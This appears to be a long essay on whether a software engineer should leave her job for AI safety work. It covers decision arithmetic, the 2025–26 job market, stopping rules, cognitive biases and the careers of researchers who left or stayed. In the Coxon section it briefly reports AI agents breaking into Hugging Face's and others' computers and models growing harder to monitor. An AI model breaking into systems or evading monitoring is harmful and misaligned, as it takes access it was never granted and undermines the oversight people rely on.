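The engineer can learn a lot about her chances before she resigns. The value of information is how much better she can expect her decision to turn out if she learns something first, and she can calculate it from the payoffs she has already chosen.

With p at 10 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of a useful post, changing career outright is worth 1.23. Suppose the 30 per cent is an average of two equally likely cases: she suits the work and has a 60 per cent chance, or she doesn't and has none. She would find out which from a trial. If it goes well, changing is worth 0.6 × 20 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.56. If it goes badly, she stays at the records company, which is worth 1. The average is 1.28, which is 0.05 more than changing outright. Ten years of her present work count as 1, so the trial is worth half a year of that work, and she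 should refuse any trial that would lose her more than that.

The trial helps her only if it gives a bad result. Without it, she would resign, spend a year looking for a post she could never get, and lose 0.1. The trial has an even chance of sparing her that loss, so it is worth 0.05. Because the gain comes only from avoiding that loss, the trial would still be worth only 0.05 if p were 25 per cent.

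At p = 4 per cent, the trial would not help her decide. Even with a 60 per cent chance of a post, changing would be worth only 0.84, so she would stay whatever she learned. A test is worth running only if some result would change her choice. Before each one, she can write down what she would do after a good result and after a bad one, and skip the test if the two answers are the same. A course may still be worth taking as training, even if its result would not affect her decision.

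The trial is useful only if it is accurate enough for a bad result to change her decision. Suppose it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. After a bad result there would still be a 20 per cent chance that she suits the work, and changing would be worth 0.2 × 1.56 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.03, compared with 1 for staying. She would change anyway, so the trial would be worth nothing. At 90 per cent accuracy she would stay after a bad result, but the trial would be worth only 0.017, or about two months of her present work. A single rejection letter is much less accurate than either trial, because most good applicants receive them too.

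### Tests in order of cost

It makes sense to start with the shortest tests, since a clear answer from one of them makes the rest unnecessary. The hours below are rough estimates.

| Test | Cost | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and a short course | 20 to 30 hours | Whether the problems hold her attention |
| A small project | A weekend | Whether she can do a piece of the work, and wants to do another |
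| Conversations with people who hire | An hour each | Which of her skills they lack |
| Applications | An hour or two each, plus any work tests | How she compares with other candidates |
| A fellowship | About ten weeks away from her job | How well she does the work under supervision |
| Leave of absence | Three months to a year | Whether she could do it for years |

Todd, in his interview with Qureshi, recommends much the same sequence, starting with eleven readings and a course from BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety. He also points listeners to a three-month guide by Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running organisations in the field suggested ways for newcomers to build their skills, most often BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS, a research fellowship. Their answers show what employers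 recommend, but not how many people find work after taking a course.

For her weekend project, the engineer could test whether an AI model that summarises patient records leaves out allergies when the user asks for a short summary. If she publishes the result, employers can judge her work as well as her CV.

Todd suggests asking people at an organisation how someone with her skills might help, and what she should do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. She should give general encouragement, which commits the speaker to nothing, less weight than an offer to pay her for ten hours of work.

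Some applications include paid work tests. Jim Chapman was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant when he decided in 2023 to move into work on existential risk. In *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, he reports that in the first four months of 2025 he did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid him $1,510, or about $56 an hour. But applicants can face a long wait. MATS set a deadline of 18 January for its summer 2026 programme and told applicants to expect decisions between mid-March and early April, after possible reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews.

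A fellowship takes more time than any other test short of a full leave of absence, though it doesn't necessarily cost the most money. The autumn 2026 MATS programme offered ten weeks with a mentor, $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). The first application took an hour or two. Fellows work mainly in Berkeley or London, and MATS allows remote participation only for exceptional candidates.

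None of these tests measures the risk from AI. She might love the work even if AI is harmless, and every employer might reject her even if AI is about to cause a catastrophe. What she learns on a course can change her estimate of p, but her marks aren't evidence about the risk. She should therefore keep one record of how well she does and another of what she has learned about the danger. Otherwise, enjoying a summer with clever colleagues may influence her estimate of p.

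### The job market in 2025 and 2026

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). Language models screened the applications and scored those that passed, and only about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors. In the track for experimental research, research skills made up half of the score and technical execution 35 per cent. Software engineering was 30 per cent of the technical part, so the engineer's main strength would count for about a tenth of her score. If MATS turned her down, she would learn little about whether a safety organisation wants someone to build its software.

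MATS says that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. If the engineer were a typical applicant, with a one in 18 chance of getting in, her chance of reaching a post by this route would be about 4.4 per cent. That is below the 9 per cent she needs at p = 10 per cent to justify resigning, but applying is well worth an hour or two of her evening while she still has her job.

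The 80 per cent is hard to interpret. In late 2025 MATS surveyed its more than 450 former fellows, and 123 replied. The results table shows 83 to 100 per cent of each group working at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. MATS warns that successful people were more likely to reply. The larger gap is that the survey leaves out the 2,080 or so applicants who got no offer. Someone who can beat 17 others for a place might have found a job without the fellowship, so to measure what the programme adds, MATS would have to follow both people who narrowly won a place and people who narrowly missed one.

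Entry-level vacancies in AI safety are scarce. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations. About four (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, and 46 per cent had a senior title. This is one person's count on one day. It leaves out the big AI companies, organisations whose vacancies a program can't read, and jobs that employers fill through people they know.

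The count helps explain how employers can complain of a shortage while thousands of applicants are turned down. Employers lack experienced people, and many applicants have no experience. The engineer falls between the two groups because she has about ten years of experience in programming but none in AI safety. Her chances may depend on which group an employer puts her in, and she can find that out by asking.

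Ordinary engineering jobs are also hard to get. According to Gem, a recruiting software company, 0.2 per cent of engineering applications lead to a hire (*Talent Intelligence Report*, 2026). That figure includes careless and unsuitable applications, so a good candidate should do better. Still, heavy competition for safety jobs isn't a sign that the field is unusually closed.

Estimates of how long the move takes also differ. Todd thinks people can enter some roles within a couple of months. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. Chapman reports in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* that by the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, meetings with about 140 people and 21 job applications. He then applied for another 27 jobs in four months. Both estimates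 could be right, because Todd was talking mainly about operations, communications and policy, while the longer one is for research engineers. Todd knows many people who succeeded, but the engineer would also need to know how many took the same steps and didn't find a job.

Almost everyone who has collected figures on this market has a stake in it, as an adviser, a training programme or a vendor. MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, but describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. A record of everyone who began looking for work in a given month and what they were doing a year later would be more useful to her than all of these figures together.

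### Savings, dependants and the way back

Suppose the engineer's household spends £3,000 a month and she has saved £30,000. If she resigned before searching, her savings would last ten months, which is less than the year she may need. If she kept her job and searched for eight hours a week, it would take her about 21 months to match Chapman's first 740 hours. Searching full time, she would reach that total in under five months, though employers would not reply any faster. As a compromise, she could do the reading, project and conversations in the evenings, and ask for leave only when an employer or fellowship has made an offer.

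Responsibilities to other people can reverse the order in which it makes sense to try the tests. A single person may give up little by taking a paid fellowship in Berkeley, while a parent of two small children might find it harder than six months of evening work. Emily Marais, a web designer who describes her attempt to enter the field in *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety*, wrote in the comments that she would love to see opportunities that didn't require relocating for months at a time.

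Immigration rules can make resigning much riskier. A worker whose visa depends on her employer may have only weeks to find another sponsor before she has to leave the country. In the United States, people on H-1B visas have generally had up to 60 days. A fellowship stipend may not count as employment, and a small charity may never have sponsored a visa. Before she gives notice, she should get written answers about how long she could stay and whether the new position would qualify her for a visa, from an immigration lawyer if necessary.

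So far the engineer has assumed that if she finds no post, she can return to the records company after a year. Her break-even probability depends heavily on that assumption.

| What happens if she finds no post | Value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| She returns after three months' leave | 0.975 | 5.3% |
| She returns after a year | 0.9 | 6.2% |
| She needs a second year to find similar work | 0.8 | 7.3% |
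| She finds only work that does half as much good | 0.5 | 10.8% |

In the last row she should stay even at p = 10 per cent, so a signed agreement that lets her return could matter as much as a large change in her opinion of AI. The first row is slightly too favourable, because she is less likely to find a post in three months than in a year.

She can't assume that another employer would hire her. Experienced engineers have told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, that they struggle to get interviews, and one director of engineering said his small company had given up on unsolicited applications because AI had produced too many. An adviser writing in 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* expects AI to keep advancing quickly, but tells a student to stay employable in case progress stalls. The engineer might do this by continuing to write software in her new job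 and having lunch with her old manager twice a year.

### Experiments on career choices

People who change jobs are often happier afterwards, but they may have had better prospects to begin with. To isolate the effect of the change itself, a researcher would have to make people change jobs at random. The economist Steven Levitt found a way to approximate this.

Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on a website. One side meant they should make a change and the other meant they should leave things as they were, for at least two months, but they were free to ignore the result. He collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job, and surveyed people two and six months later. He also surveyed friends or relatives whom some of them had named.

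On important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose coin landed on change were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people whose coin landed on no change. Since the coin was random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike, so Levitt could estimate the effect of changing by dividing the difference in their happiness by the difference in how many changed. He found no clear effect after two months, but estimated that changing raised happiness after six months by about 2.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

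The result for jobs alone is much weaker. After six months, people whose coin toss came up "quit" were 7 percentage points more likely to have quit than those whose toss came up "stay", and about 0.36 points happier on average. Dividing the difference in happiness by the difference in quitting rates gives an estimated gain from quitting of 5.2 points, which is enormous on a scale that spans only nine. The division also multiplies any error in the 0.36 by about 14. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7, so the experiment suggests that quitting helped these people but gives little idea of how much.

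The participants were also unusual. Most came through Levitt's podcast, blog and similar outlets. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they liked the idea of settling a dilemma with a coin. Far fewer responded after six months than after two, and those who had followed the coin were more likely to respond. Levitt used reports from participants' friends to check for several biases and found no strong bias in his main estimates, but he had too little data from friends to test the causal result for happiness.

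*Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2021), the published version, again finds that people whose coin toss came up for change were happier six months later. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt offers the rule of thumb that anyone who can't decide should choose the change. The rule doesn't settle the engineer's choice, even if p is about 6 per cent and she is close to indifferent, because Levitt measured people's own happiness and she is undecided about how much good she would do for others. His result should ease her fear that she would regret resigning, if she resembles his volunteers.

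Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two randomised trials of career advice. In one, 134 people applied for a one-hour advice call, and the organisation invited 68 of them at random. In the other, 321 people applied for an online course of about nine weeks, and it invited 161. It sent the remaining applicants an apology. Six months later, it asked both invited and uninvited applicants about their attitudes, plans and actions, and how much good they expected to do.

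People invited to a call were about ten percentage points more likely than the others to say they had found a new role that could help them do more for animals. The course seemed to change people's plans. But rejected applicants were less likely to answer the second survey, so those who did answer may not have been typical. The research group Rethink Priorities analysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. An economist who had advised on the study said he wasn't sure anyone could be confident that the services had any effect.

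The trials give the engineer a modest reason to book a call with an adviser, which takes an hour. They tested the advice, not the careers people chose afterwards. Neither the trials nor Levitt's experiment assigned anyone to leave a secure job for AI safety work or measured whether people went on to do more good, so the engineer can't derive her 20 units or her 30 per cent chance from them.

### Writing the stopping conditions

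If the engineer begins a trial, she should decide beforehand what would end it. She might write:

- **Date:** "If I have no offer by 30 June, I stop looking and tell my manager I'm staying."
- **Money:** "If our savings fall to £18,000, which is six months' spending, I go back to paid work."
- **Result:** "If I apply for 21 suitable posts without one interview, I give up the idea of resigning."
- **Evidence:** "If p is below 6 per cent at my next review, I stay where I am."

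The calculation behind the number 21 starts from her initial estimate of a 50 per cent chance that she suits the work. Suppose each application has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an interview if she suits the work and a 2 per cent chance if she doesn't. The chance of 21 failures in a row is then 0.9²¹, or 11 per cent, if she suits it and 0.98²¹, or 65 per cent, if she doesn't. After 21 failures, the probability that she suits the work has fallen to about 14 per cent. Her chance of a post is 60 per cent of that, or about 8.6 per cent, which is just below the 9 per cent that would justify resigning.

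| Applications without an interview | Probability that she suits the work | Chance of a post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 24% |
| 10 | 30% | 18% |
| 21 | 14% | 8.6% |

She should count interviews rather than rejections. Chapman had 50 rejections, but he also had eight interviews with five organisations in the first four months of 2025, so a rule like hers would not have stopped him. She can also keep applying from her present job after the 21st failure, since that takes an evening rather than a year.

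Giving a copy of the conditions to her husband or a friend would help. Levitt's volunteers were poor at predicting what they would do. Of those who said before the toss that they were certain to make a change within two months, only about 80 per cent did so when the coin came up for change, and fewer than half when it came up against it.

### When the evidence changes

The condition about evidence needs more care, because she may already half expect what she will learn. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith describes people who were calm about AI until they tried a new model, and then became much more worried. The model was about as good as they had expected, so they could have worried sooner.

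The rule he applies is that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to end up there. Suppose the engineer is waiting for a safety report. Her credence in the combined claim is 10 per cent, and she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the report will be alarming enough to raise it to 30. If x is her credence after a report that isn't alarming, then:

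0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × x = 10

so x = 5 per cent. The absence of the alarming result has to lower her credence, and it takes her below her break-even of about 6 per cent. She can write the plan down before the report comes out: at 30 per cent she changes career, and at 5 per cent she stays. If a calm report leaves her at 10, she was wrong about how much it would tell her, or she is ignoring it.

The engineer can also use this rule to check whether her credence is already too low. Carlsmith found that his original estimate of 5 per cent was. He had put the chance that people would build the relevant systems by 2070 at 65 per cent, and together the two figures implied that he would put the danger at only about 8 per cent once such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that could out-think people in science and strategy, he expected to be more frightened than that. The engineer could ask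 what p would be if, two years from now, an AI system could do most of her job. If her answer is 20 per cent, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of such a system by then, p should be at least 14 per cent today.

She can still sometimes expect her worry to grow. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10 per cent. She can predict this rise without having made a mistake, because the smaller chance that her estimate will drop to zero balances it. Someone who expects transformative AI to arrive but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position,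 and may reasonably grow more worried as it gets nearer.

Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that new evidence will multiply their credence by x. If the engineer's credence is now 10 per cent, she should think she has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 30 per cent, and at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching 90. If she feels sure that she will reach 30 per cent within a year, her credence is already higher than 10 per cent.

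All this assumes that the engineer trusts her later judgement. Carlsmith gives an exception: someone with a fear of flying may know that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to adopt that opinion at home. He thinks his future self will usually be better informed about AI, but says this is a judgement call. He also warns against keeping an old estimate just to be consistent. If the engineer decides that her 10 per cent was a mistake, she should correct it and say so.

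### Staying too long and leaving too soon

People often put more into a failing plan because they chose it. In an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976, business students played executives dividing a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions to fund and then learned that the division had done badly. They gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who heard the same bad news about a division somebody else had chosen gave it about $9 million. Staw called this escalating commitment. The money wasn't real, but someone who has resigned, moved house and told her friends that she is helping to prevent a catastrophe has more to justify than the students did.

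In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared ways of reducing the effect. One that worked was to set a minimum target in advance and change course if the results fell short, which is what the engineer's conditions do. Another was to judge people on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Her husband could help with that by agreeing now that an honest trial that ends in June won't be a failure.

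She could also make the opposite mistake and leave whenever the news is reassuring. Once she has a post, she no longer has to allow for the risk of not finding one. The next ten years there are worth 20p, and going back is worth about 0.95 if she loses half a year looking for work, so the two are equal when p is just under 5 per cent. A fall in p from 10 per cent to 5.5 would therefore be a good reason not to begin the change, but not a reason to give up a post she already holds. The calculation counts only what she would lose by moving now and ignores what she has already given up, so staying on this basis isn't escalating commitment.

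Without such a gap she could waste years. Suppose her credence follows the headlines from 10 per cent to 4 and back twice, and she loses six months changing jobs each time. The four moves would take up two of her ten years. Someone who acted on every revision of the AI forecasts since 2025 could easily have done this. She could instead review p every six months, and leave the post only if p is below 5 per cent at two reviews in a row. Between reviews she would act only on events she had listed beforehand, such as her organisation running out of money or a discovery that its work helps to sell a system she thinks dangerous.

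## What recorded career decisions show

Others have faced a choice like the engineer's, and some have publicly explained what they did. Many of the best-known accounts come from AI researchers, who also had to decide whether to stop building the technology. Someone who writes hospital software doesn't face that question.

### Changing the work

Michael Nielsen had worried a little about superintelligence since he was a teenager in the 1980s, but he had learned to distrust such worries. He grew up thinking nuclear war was likely, and later noticed that many of the direst predictions of his childhood had not come true, sometimes because people found solutions that few had foreseen. He hoped the same would happen with AI. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 stunned him, and in 2023 he set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought, which ended up taking several months. He became convinced that the risk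 was serious, though he refused to put a number on it, and he was frustrated that he still didn't know what to do.

Nielsen describes what this was like in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 had been on AI, and being a scientist was a core part of his identity, so the doubt was "sometimes gut-wrenching". He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, or taking his book on neural networks offline. He decided that any of these would be a reflex, because he had not yet investigated the underlying questions in depth. He then did so, and made the danger a subject of his research. He was at the Astera Institute in 2023 and was still there in February 2026. Few employers would allow such research, and the records company won't pay the engineer to study superintelligence.

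Yoshua Bengio also changed his subject, moving his research towards AI safety. Before ChatGPT he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In 2023 he revised this to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He could not say how likely a catastrophe was, but argued that this uncertainty was itself a reason for caution because so much was at stake. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI without goals of its own.

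Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed it. He said he was leaving so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. But he was 75, and told interviewers he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He might have retired that year anyway, so his public warnings are better evidence of how worried he was than his departure is. In 2024 he said that his own view put the risk above 50 per cent, but that he usually said 10 to 20 per cent because other people he respected thought it lower. In the terms used earlier, the first figure was his own impression and the second was his all-things-considered view.

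Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw the same systems appear and left Meta in 2025 to found an AI company.

### Leaving

In August 2025 Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because of AI. Alice Blair, who had started at MIT in 2023, was afraid that AI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may deceive their users. Both thought the years it would take to finish a degree might be the ones that mattered, though neither could know when such systems would arrive.

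Kaufman's brother, roommate and girlfriend took leave from Harvard for similar reasons, and Forbes reported that all three were working for OpenAI. So people who were close to one another and had much the same worry made very different decisions about where to work.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27. He had worked since 2023 on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, drawing on his interviews with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety job, but felt that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

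He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he reached his breaking point because AI models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he called the company far more responsible than OpenAI and remained enthusiastic about what AI could do for medicine. But he feared that competition would eventually force even a careful company to cut corners, and he left without proof that it would.

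Jacob Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after his first interviews. On 5 October he told New York City Council that developers needed to slow down, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* in The Business Times.

### Staying while sharing the fear

Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align such systems and that more senior employees are more worried.

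Their jobs help explain how the same belief can lead to opposite choices. Coxon left a job making Anthropic's models more capable, whereas Hubinger would be leaving one trying to make them safe. But Coxon had also turned down safety work, so the three seem to disagree too about whether such work inside a company reduces the danger or helps the company race. Nielsen's doubts about alignment work concern the same question.

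In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and they did not have to resign to speak out. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining from within it "voice". He warned that when the people who care most about a problem leave first, an organisation loses those most likely to complain.

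Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to mounting concern. That suggests speaking up can work, though the companies were also dealing with models that had broken into other people's computers. And on 28 August OpenAI started training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. An employee who stays to slow things down should be able to say what would show that she had failed, because otherwise she could give the same reason for staying every year.

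### Declining, and going back

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. He did this work without being a firm believer in the danger. In 2023 he put the chance that the current race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent. He stayed for two years and designed a way to mark AI-written text so that software could later identify it, but OpenAI did not release it while he was there. In 2024 he went back to his university, which had kept his post open. He gave up little that he couldn't recover, but few people outside universities can get leave on such terms.

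Mrinank Sharma, who led safety work at Anthropic, left in early 2026 and turned to poetry. He said he would move back to Britain and become "invisible for a period of time", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI’s safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, which mocked his resignation letter. In the letter he warned that the world was in peril, so his departure doesn't show that he had come to think the danger was small. People can leave the field because they are tired or want a different life.

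Others studied the case closely, were not convinced, and went on to different kinds of work. Nuño Sempere published a long account of his scepticism in 2023, objecting that people had searched harder for arguments on one side. He later helped to found Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for signs of many kinds of catastrophe. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had spent years measuring AI progress at Epoch AI, whose research is often cited by people worried about AI. In 2025 they left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

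The best source on people with less public lives may be a set of interviews that Lukas Trötzmüller published in 2022. He spoke to members of the effective altruism movement who doubted the case for AI risk. Their reasons ranged from thinking that AI would improve slowly to distrusting the community that made the argument. All of them already knew the argument through friends who took it seriously.

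### What people say persuaded them

Surveys can reach people who would never write an essay about their career choice, but few have covered what changed the minds of newcomers to AI safety.

In early 2022 Vael Gates and colleagues interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented the main arguments about AI risk to them. When they followed up five or six months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. About 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work, though not necessarily to change jobs. If these reports are accurate, most of the people whose beliefs changed went on working as before. Some may have had good reasons, such as thinking they were badly suited to safety research.

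In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people whom it thought were doing, or likely to do, valuable work for the long-term future, and asked what had led them to it. They credited particular people as well as organisations and writers. The survey covered several causes besides AI, and Open Philanthropy was funding some of the organisations it asked about. The survey also left out people who had the same friends and read the same writers but chose other careers, so it gives little evidence of how much those influences affected career choices.

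Neither study can separate the effects of an argument, a friend, a job offer and a startling new model, because these often occur together. A student may read an essay because her friend sent it, and then apply for a job because ChatGPT made the essay seem urgent. To tell the influences apart, researchers would have to survey people while they were deciding, including those who then did nothing. No such survey seems to exist for AI safety.

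### Why the accounts mislead as a group

Written accounts overrepresent people who change career, because people who stay usually have no story to tell. Suppose 1,000 people examine the case for AI risk, and 100 of them change career while 900 stay. If 30 of the 100 write about it but only 9 of the 900 do, a reader will find 39 accounts, 77 per cent of them by people who changed career, even though only 10 per cent of the original 1,000 did.

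The accounts also make career changes look more successful than they are. Suppose that 40 of the 100 do well in their new careers and 60 don't. If half of those who do well write about it, and one in six of the others, she will read 20 stories of success and 10 of failure. The success rate will look like 67 per cent when it is 40. This bias adds to the effect of Trammell's filter, in which sceptics leave the discussion early.

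Readers then notice only some of the stories that people write. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention when others who had said similar things did not. Someone who resigns expecting as much attention as Coxon received will almost certainly be disappointed.

The engineer could avoid some of this by choosing people before she knows their stories. If a course organiser will forward a message to everyone who took the course in one month of 2024, she can ask what they do now, and write again to those who don't answer.

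Even an honest account may give the wrong reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and none mentioned the position. People think more about choosing a career than choosing stockings, but they also have more time to revise their memory of why they chose. Someone who went to Berkeley because she was bored and had friends there may sincerely remember going because she was worried about superintelligence.

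Prominent people also risk less. Hinton was at retirement age, and Bengio was a professor with a worldwide reputation. Coxon gave up valuable shares but had skills that many companies want. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked there for years and presumably already owned their shares. These people can show the engineer how someone might reason about the danger, but somebody who has had to live through a year without a salary could better advise her on how to do that.

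### Why a quiet decade would not settle it

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in five experiments published in 1988. In one, students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor decided to operate, knowing that 8 per cent of such patients die from the operation. The man recovered in some versions of the story and died in others. The students rated the doctor's thinking as better when the man lived, although the doctor had the same information in either case.

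Baron and Hershey found the same effect, called outcome bias, with gambles for money. Students rated a choice more highly when the option the person had turned down did badly. When asked, students said that outcomes shouldn't count in such judgements, but their ratings still depended on them. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment with almost 700 people in 2023 and found the bias again.

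Suppose the engineer joins a safety organisation and no catastrophe happens in the next ten years. She thought this was the most likely result even when she left, because she put the chance that the danger was real at about 17 per cent. The quiet decade therefore doesn't show that she was foolish to leave, though her old colleagues may say so. Suppose that, for her, a real danger meant a one in five chance of catastrophe within those ten years. Out of 1,000 cases like hers, the danger is real in 170, and 136 of those stay quiet, as do the other 830. After a quiet decade, her estimate should fall to 136 out of 966, or about 14 per cent.

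That is a small change, and none of it shows that she reasoned badly in 2026. The decade might also have been quiet partly because people like her worked on the problem.

A decade without catastrophe is much stronger evidence against a bolder forecast. If she had thought that a real danger meant a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, only 17 of the 170 cases would pass without one, and her estimate should fall from 17 per cent to 2 per cent. If AI had hardly improved by then, she would also have learned that her timeline was wrong, whether or not a catastrophe had occurred.

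Outcome bias would work in the other direction after a disaster. People would praise everyone who had quit their job over AI, including someone who did it on a whim and spent the decade unemployed.

### Pressures that pass for evidence

Money is the easiest pressure to see. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer gained from making the company look valuable. He still had shares in OpenAI. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which gave Coxon's former colleagues a strong reason to wait. If someone says she will leave once a project is finished, and the project always ends just after her next shares vest, she is probably choosing the date for the money. The engineer's salary may have a less dramatic effect, making every weakness in the case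 for AI risk seem decisive to her. A paid fellowship may have the opposite effect on a new graduate.

Friends' opinions are harder to discount, because friends also supply real information. Before resigning, Coxon talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, who told him it was the right decision. Kokotajlo knew the industry well, but he was likely to approve, because he had left OpenAI in 2024 and had been willing to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. In a conventional office, pressure from friends would favour staying.

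*If you don’t feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, a post about fellowships in AI safety, describes how uncomfortable it is to tell a mentor that you don't know why superintelligence would threaten humanity's existence. The most confused people are the least likely to say so, which makes everyone else seem sure. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People copied the wrong answer about a third of the time, and about three-quarters less often when one of the actors answered correctly. So the engineer would benefit from having one friend in the field who doubts the danger and one at the records company who takes it seriously.

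The wish to matter can make a person believe in a danger she could help prevent, or deny one she helped create. Bengio wrote in 2023 that AI researchers find it hard to accept such conclusions because they then have to question their own role and the value of their work. The engineer could ask herself whether she would still want to move if the job were keeping a safety organisation's accounts, unknown to anyone outside it. If only prominent jobs appeal to her, the danger may not be her main reason for moving.

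Fear makes people want to do something, whether or not it would help. Taking a textbook offline might have made Nielsen feel better, but people could still have learned about neural networks elsewhere. Fear can also keep someone in her current job, since losing a salary is easier to picture than losing control of an AI system. She can check any plan by asking who would be safer if it worked.

Embarrassment about holding an odd belief usually makes people more likely to stay in their current career. A public warning can draw ridicule, as when PC Gamer covered Sharma's letter and joked that perhaps his shares had just vested. In private, an embarrassed person may talk about AI risk only as a joke, or call her interest in it "research". Once she has told everybody that she is leaving, embarrassment makes it harder to change her mind and adds to escalating commitment.

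### Distress and burnout

Some of these people suffered. Nielsen had a crisis, and Bengio told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Their accounts can't show how common such distress is, and nobody seems to have measured it in a representative sample of people who work on AI risk.

The nearest large study is a 2021 survey about climate change, in which Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and about 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The answers were self-reported in an online questionnaire, so the figures don't measure illness, but they suggest that worry about a distant and disputed danger can be a burden now.

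Working on the danger may relieve the worry or make it worse. For a 2009 paper, Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson surveyed 982 zookeepers, people with a similar devotion to their work, at 157 American zoos. Keepers who felt called to the job found it more meaningful and important. They were also more willing to give up pay, comfort and free time, and more likely to suspect managers of exploiting them. The keepers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show that a calling causes these things. Still, a safety researcher who thinks each evening off might lead to deaths will find it hard to take one, and people do poor work when they are exhausted.

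If the engineer has slept badly for weeks because she is worried about AI, she should see a doctor before she resigns, and treat any decision she makes until she has done so as provisional. Neither her distress nor her colleague's calm is evidence of how large the risk is.

### Judging a decision without knowing how it ends

An outsider can judge how well someone decided by asking about things that person could have known or done at the time:

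1. Did they say what they believed, and how sure they were, before they acted?
2. Did they listen to a capable person who had no reason to agree with them?
3. Did they compare several ways of helping, or only leaving and staying?
4. Could they, and the people who depended on them, bear the loss if they were wrong?
5. Did they say what would make them change course?

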